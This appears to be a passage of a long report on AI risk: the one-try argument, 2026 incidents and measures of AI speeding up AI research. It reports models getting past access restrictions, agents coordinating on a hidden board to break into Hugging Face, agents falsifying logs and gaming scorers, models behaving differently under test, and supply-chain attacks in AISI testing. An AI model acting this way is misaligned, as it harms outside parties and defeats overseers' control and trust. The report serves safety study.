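2. The model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Good results then describe how it acts under observation, and users may meet something else.
3. The first failure that matters is too large to learn from. Even a developer who understood exactly what went wrong would have no chance to apply the lesson.

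A developer can misjudge what the next model will do because the model has new abilities or recognizes when it is being tested. Irreversibility is a separate problem, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterward. Suppose that each of ten successive models brings one new kind of fault, and that the developer has a 90% chance of finding each fault in time. On average it misses one. If the faults do limited damage, that is a respectable record, and the developer repairs the one it missed. If any missed fault would be fatal, the chance of getting through all ten models is only about 35%.

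This calculation treats every fault as equally dangerous and equally easy to find. Yudkowsky thinks the early faults are nearly harmless, while the late ones are fatal and much harder to find because no earlier model will have shown them.

### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky made this case most fully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He accepted that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weak systems. But he argued that at some point a developer will run a system able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and nobody will be able to learn from that error. He called this the first critical try and thought most of the danger came from it. He did not claim that alignment is impossible, and he expected that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

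Developers can't let a model make lethal mistakes in order to correct them, so they have to train it in conditions where its mistakes are harmless and rely on the good behaviour lasting when conditions change. Yudkowsky thought that conditions change drastically as a system goes from low to high intelligence, because it gains more options both in the world and in its own thinking. An AI that could never have overpowered its developers has never faced a real choice about whether to do so. Researchers can stage that choice with a weaker model, but Yudkowsky expected this training to produce shallow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence.

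He also gave a rough argument about the order in which problems appear. One problem is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive the people training it. Without other information, one might guess that this comes about halfway through the problems that superintelligence will bring, so about half of them would appear only after the AI had begun to hide its behaviour. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but to be safe they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

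Fixing a model can also mislead developers. If they detect signs of bad intentions and train the model until the signs disappear, they reward both better intentions and better concealment.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that good behaviour can break down late. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years, through the invention of farming, they roughly did. Then a short burst of technological progress brought contraception, and people kept their desires but stopped producing the result that selection had favoured. He admitted this is a single case, but it is the only one in which a training process has produced general intelligence.

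A deadline makes this worse. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He thought that either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single try with unlimited time would put people in serious trouble, and he believed they face both a deadline and a single try.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compared the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring back for repair after launch.

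### What Christiano and Amodei dispute

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that experiments and failures before that try can teach nothing about alignment. He argued that researchers could make progress through ordinary science, because they already had small models of alignment failures to study and standards for understanding a model's internals that they could not yet meet.

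He also denied that training requires a drastic leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually rises. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected that friendliness carefully bred into people would last through the present range of human behaviour and perhaps break down only far beyond it.

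Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's list of problems that appear in order by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of what comes later, and if they solve it, they can see the remaining problems and work on those. The argument is sound, but it leaves open how long the remaining work would take. Christiano expected the transformation to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months, which would leave little time for the later problems.

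He also argued that training constantly rewards impressive results and so weeds out any AI that hides its abilities. But the AI in Yudkowsky's 2021 example, which behaves well until it can act unseen, needs to hide only its aims.

Christiano thought that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures would not force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists. If he is right, the evidence will exist, and the danger is that companies won't act on it.

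Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, challenged a different part of the pessimistic case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The usual argument is that a model that learns to pursue many goals in many settings will discover that power helps with nearly all of them, and then seek power in the real world. Amodei considered this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. He thought people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's researchers had found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among those characters. The usual argument depends on a machine pursuing one narrow goal by whatever means work best, which Amodei did not see in practice.

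One of his examples shows why he trusts experiments more than theory. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the researchers understand the tasks. Few people would have found this fix by reasoning from first principles. But because the fix depends on an odd feature of one model's psychology, it may not work on the next model.

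Amodei accepted a more moderate form of the worry, that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and that some of those behaviours will be both persistent and destructive. He wrote that training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. He thought they were especially likely to appear as AI passes from less powerful than people to more powerful, because its range of possible actions then expands radically. That is very close to Yudkowsky's argument about changed conditions. They disagree mainly about how probable a disaster is. Amodei's case against inevitability lowers that probability, but it does not show that people could recover if one of the traps caused a disaster.

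### Observations that would favour each side

The two sides expect different things from successive models, and researchers can check some of them now.

| What to check | Expected if lessons carry over | Expected if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a new model | Weaker models showed milder versions | Weaker models gave no sign of them |
| Repairs to the old model | They still work on the new one | The fault returns, or becomes harder to see |
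| Behaviour in tests and in use | It stays similar | The gap grows as models improve |
| Several safeguards at once | They fail separately, and the others hold | They fail together after a gain in ability |

Nobody can test Yudkowsky's most important claim, that the first critical failure will be irreversible, by observation. A long series of repaired faults is compatible with his view, since he expects failures in weaker systems to be survivable. But his claim that the dangerous problems appear without warning would become much less plausible if researchers wrote down beforehand which faults each new model would have and how often, and were right through several large gains in ability.

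### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

The model misbehaved in ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests had caught. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one exercise, it found a better method for training a small language model. It was told to post the result only in the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public posting. It followed the benchmark's rules and spent about an hour getting past the restriction on outside access, where earlier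 models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the posting, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, because a series of steps may have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. Then it restored limited access.

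To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It did not give detection rates, and it acknowledged that a replay does not always produce the same misbehaviour. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

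OpenAI presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment, and in some ways it was. The company found the fault while few people were using the model, the damage was slight, and the next stage of access came with better protection. A sceptic can reply that tests based on earlier models had failed on the first much more persistent model. The new tests cover faults that OpenAI has now seen, so they could miss the next new kind in the same way. Both readings seem right, but neither supports releasing models to the public, because OpenAI learned all of this from its own staff's use.

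### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI dated that account 20 July 2026. On the same day, the company established that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent here is one copy of a model that works on a task with access to software tools.

The agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what its models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company never meant to release.

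Three investigators from METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 records, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

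Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the expected answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They looked for ways to fool the program and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions, always on a small scale. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

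There is a good case that earlier lessons applied. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems look for ways to score well without doing the task properly. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that unauthorized communication and probing of its systems had increased over the run. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

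OpenAI also had protections that it did not use in the test. The instructions and surrounding software that it supplies to ChatGPT users could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also estimated that the monitoring of models' reasoning it had in place after the incident would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate does not establish what an earlier version of the monitoring would have caught.

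Other evidence suggests that lessons from one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in July, which erased the agents' first message board, but by 8 July they had created another. Yudkowsky had warned that problems may return after a first patch. The agents' cooperation was also largely new. OpenAI believes that agents it had trained to work together on shared tasks carried the habit over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. Tests of one agent at a time could hardly have revealed what hundreds would do together.

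On balance, the incident is better evidence that OpenAI failed to use its lessons than that it had none to use. This fits Christiano's view that institutions are the harder problem. But it should not reassure OpenAI much, because the one-try argument applies equally if developers have the warning and overlook it. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Even so, OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

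A much smaller incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond what the testers had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and this quick response let it learn from the incident with little harm.

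OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. But no developer can ensure that people will be able to recover from the first large failure.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

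Greater recognition of tests can make a model look safer without any change in how it treats real users. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognizes 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, and if it recognizes 90%, they will measure only 1%. The distortion is modest at the recognition rates that Apollo and OpenAI reported, but it would become severe if recognition kept rising. Measured recognition rates also omit any recognition that researchers cannot detect.

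Anthropic has evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour. According to Amodei, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of the company's pre-release alignment tests as tests. In a separate experiment, researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse.

The experiment supports Anthropic's way of working, because researchers with full access to a model found that its belief that it was being tested distorted the results. They can partly correct for this by suppressing the belief and seeing what changes. But the rise in test awareness during training supports the pessimists. If it continues, behavioural tests will become less informative as models become more dangerous, and the correction will have to work on models whose inner workings nobody has yet studied.

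A model that recognises it is being tested does not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and they kept going partly because they were thinking about how it would score them. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also take risks that it would avoid in the real world, so a bad test result can overstate the danger.

### Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra

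OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. It based this partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the findings by the security company Socket. Although the total fell, warnings about searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

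Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release testing, Astra completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI tested Astra in a simulated environment, with the filters that normally block such attacks switched off. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

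Both assessments can be correct, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in the uncommon cases that matter most for safety. OpenAI measured how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work, where serious trouble is rare, while AISI measured what it does when it has an opportunity to attack.

The rate of completed attacks also depends on both willingness and skill. If Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded about a fifth of the time and Astra nearly always, the results would match AISI's figures. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra did more of the activity that leads up to an attack, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers. One improvement was that Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and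 it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The rise from none in GPT-5.5 to 6.3% in Sol and 29.2% in Astra can be used to argue for or against the premise that lessons from one model hold for the next. Sol showed a milder version of Astra's fault, as Christiano would expect, so a developer who ran this test on Sol would have had a warning, but one who stopped at GPT-5.5 would not. AISI also said that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the models, so part of the warning depended on something having already gone wrong. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

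Abilities can change more abruptly than this. In December 2026 AISI published results from a simulated company network it had built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time, while Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Both successful models did their own security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Recording only success or failure also hides partial progress, so Sol may have come closer than its score suggests. Still, anyone who predicted the next model's abilities from Sol's failures would have been badly wrong.

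AISI's tests of Astra were good at finding faults related to ones that had already caused problems. The institute wrote that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent and open technical question. In the meantime, developers can limit the damage from an unforeseen fault by restricting what a new model can access and how many copies run at once, but those limits also have to hold against a model more capable than any the developers have tested.

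## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

Faster research leaves a developer less time to study one model before a stronger one replaces it, and AI systems now do part of that research. Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson could only argue about this feedback loop from theory, history and analogy. Researchers can now measure parts of it, although most of the figures come from the companies that build the models.

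### What would make the loop sustain itself

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" very differently. In a note for METR (2026), two economists who model the process found that some writers apply it whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI development without people.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a chain of gains in which each system helps build a next one that needs less work to achieve a similar gain, or that gets a bigger gain from the same resources. A single burst of faster research is not enough. Faster progress is also poor evidence, because more people and machines working in parallel can speed up progress even while each improvement takes more work. AI companies have been adding both very quickly.

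Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the idea into a test. They hold the number of researchers and the supply of chips fixed, and ask whether AI alone would still make progress accelerate. Their loop has three links:

1. A more capable model adds to the total research effort.
2. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, so that developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability.
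3. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model.

The strength of a link is roughly the percentage rise in its output for a 1% rise in its input. If the product of the three strengths exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips. The product plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, except that economists can try to measure it.

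An AI that did all the research could still fail this test if the remaining problems became harder more quickly than the AI improved. Research could also accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked this possibility.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a new model ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

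| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is ten times faster | Overall speed if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Human review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

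Experiments may limit the speedup more than review does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips to run it. Nobody knows how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and the one study the economists cite was inconclusive.

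Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of whatever AI has made faster, which raises output, but the added tasks are often less valuable. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic cited the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

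### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company introduced its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought the growth in AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap".

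In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to doubt such estimates. METR had found that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues measured programmers' work directly and found that AI tools made them less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own productivity.

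Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The models can be compared fairly because the task stayed the same, but Anthropic warned against reading the result as a real speed-up in training. The size of the measured speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

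METR ran a similar test with much less room for improvement. It used a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that fail. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the low-hanging ones. Anthropic's exercise still had many easy improvements left to find, whereas people had already found most of those in METR's contest. Frontier developers work on code that experts have optimized for years, so METR's test is probably closer to their situation.

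A third experiment covered more of the research process. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the experiment tested only the part of research that remains once someone has found the right score to improve, though that part is large. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

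Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive direction, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's proposed next step with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

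These percentages overstate how often the models would beat researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor decision. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a poor decision one time in ten, a model that beats them on 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would beat them about 24% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

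In response to the objection about judgement, Anthropic argues that AI research seldom depends on it. It says major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This is a fair description of much recent progress, and it supports a large speed-up but not an unlimited one. If setting directions takes 5% of the work and humans still do it, research can become at most 20 times as fast, however good AI is at the rest.

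All these results concern how a model's abilities affect research effort, so they support only that part of the claim that self-improvement feeds on itself. Except for METR's test, they are all Anthropic's own reports.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

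Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records of July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. An error in how Claude assesses its own contribution could therefore affect both the investigation and the ratings.

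Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks Claude leads had made up 26% of the total time and now took none, while everything else stayed the same, research would be only 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks it collaborates on, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The rapid rise since February matters more than the level. If Claude came to lead nearly all the work, human supervision would become the main limit on speed, and a company under pressure would be tempted to supervise less.

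*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much AI automates research. It proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

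Spending on agents shows that researchers find them useful, but a company can spend four times as much on them and get only slightly better models. OpenAI's figures are more informative about whether one project will pull ahead of the others. At least two leading companies are automating their research at once, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole industry accelerating together than to his imaginary UberTool. The evidence is thin, though, because the companies publish different measures, which makes it impossible to tell which one is gaining more from automating its research.

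Anthropic's formal assessments are more cautious than its essay. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had already reached the top of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company was relying on impressions. Neither the essay nor the system card is a disinterested measurement, because Anthropic benefits commercially when Claude looks useful and avoids extra obligations when Claude stays below a threshold.

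### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for the whole loop. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that research effort must roughly double for efficiency to double. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points would therefore have to double research effort without any more people or chips, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

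The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave its engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the engineers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to their productivity. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under 50%, so progress would gradually slow if the companies stopped adding people and chips. In the growth formula from the earlier worked example, *e* would be below zero.

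The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and published estimates of that growth differ widely. The table applies the economists' method to several estimates they list, assuming in each case that research effort triples each year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research productivity needed for each ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
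| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But tenfold growth does not fit the index well. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the index should rise by about 25 points a year. Anthropic's best models have gained about 14 points a year on its own version of the index. With threefold growth in efficiency, the expected rise is about 17 points, which is much closer. The fourfold gain in productivity is also probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range that METR found in a survey of technical workers, each point added only about 4%.

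So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. More worryingly, the link from ability to research effort may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points would hide a sharp rise in the last few. The two METR writers called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

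Older evidence points towards diminishing returns to research. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, find a similar result if AI itself adds nothing to the effort. These studies cannot show what happens when each improvement also adds to the research workforce, because until recently no improvement did.

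An acceleration could also start and then stop. Some parts of an AI system have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Some algorithmic advances seem to help mainly in large training runs, so automated researchers might find improvements that developers couldn't use until they had more chips.

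AI research may also accelerate without much effect on other abilities. Automated researchers improve fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. In most cases that data does not exist, and the essay argues that simulations cannot replace it. If this is right, rapid automated research might produce a system that was superb at programming and mathematics but mediocre at running a company or a government. That would count against the classic picture of superintelligence, but such a system could still be dangerous. Hacking might also improve quickly, because a computer can usually check whether an attack on another computer has worked.

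The 15% test leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. This revenue can keep progress accelerating even if AI's direct help with research is too weak to do so on its own. This loop is slower and easier for outsiders to interrupt. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research cannot show directly whether a takeoff would be too fast for people to respond, but forecasters have tried to judge this. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that by 2029 effective computing power (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's June essay, gave a 60% chance that an AI able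 to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not necessarily bring the threefold acceleration considered in the METR study.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

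### Whether capability jumps

The capabilities index is the best evidence that AI progress is continuous, which is a separate question from how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. This steady rise is consistent with very fast growth in effective computing power, because each doubling adds roughly the same number of points.

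Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, which put it about five months ahead of ordinary progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released later, scored one point above the line, within the margin of error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but it was too early to tell. A five-month advance is noticeable, but it is far smaller than the jump in the classic picture of a hard takeoff.

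The length of tasks that AI can complete has also risen without an obvious break. In its June essay, Anthropic reported that this length had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It said Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours. The length therefore grew roughly 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but their results show no acceleration during the period when AI took over most of Anthropic's coding.

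Progress on individual tests is much less smooth. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research, models' scores rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardened network, while its successor succeeded in every completed run.

Steady improvement can cause such jumps when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one attempt in 200. At 95% it completes one in 13, and at 99% three in five. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see models go from useless to competent within a generation or two, even though accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

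An index that averages many benchmarks smooths out these jumps because they happen at different times on different tests. Its steady rise is therefore only weak evidence against a sudden leap in any particular ability, though it is good evidence against a leap in all of them at once. A developer worried about hacking or concealment has to test for each separately, and measure partial progress on the steps involved rather than wait for the first complete success.

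## Internal use of models and the brakes developers have adopted

A model can speed up AI research from the day its developer's staff start using it, which may be months before anyone else can. This is a problem for OpenAI's case for gradual release, which assumes that the public sees roughly what the laboratory has. If a model's most valuable use is building the next one, its developer has good reason to use it immediately and less reason to release it quickly to customers. The public may then get used to one system while a stronger one is already helping to design its successor. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

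A delay of fixed length also leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer that keeps a model to itself for four months is one doubling ahead of its customers. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same delay puts it two doublings ahead, and its staff have a model that can handle tasks four times as long as the customers' model can. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of AI companies, reports that METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times).

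### Models the public could not use

When Anthropic surveyed its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, no outside organization had access to the model. Anthropic gave access to a few selected organizations in April. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model during those months.

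OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity functions. The restriction keeps those functions from attackers, but it also prevents most defenders from practising against the kind of attacks Astra makes possible.

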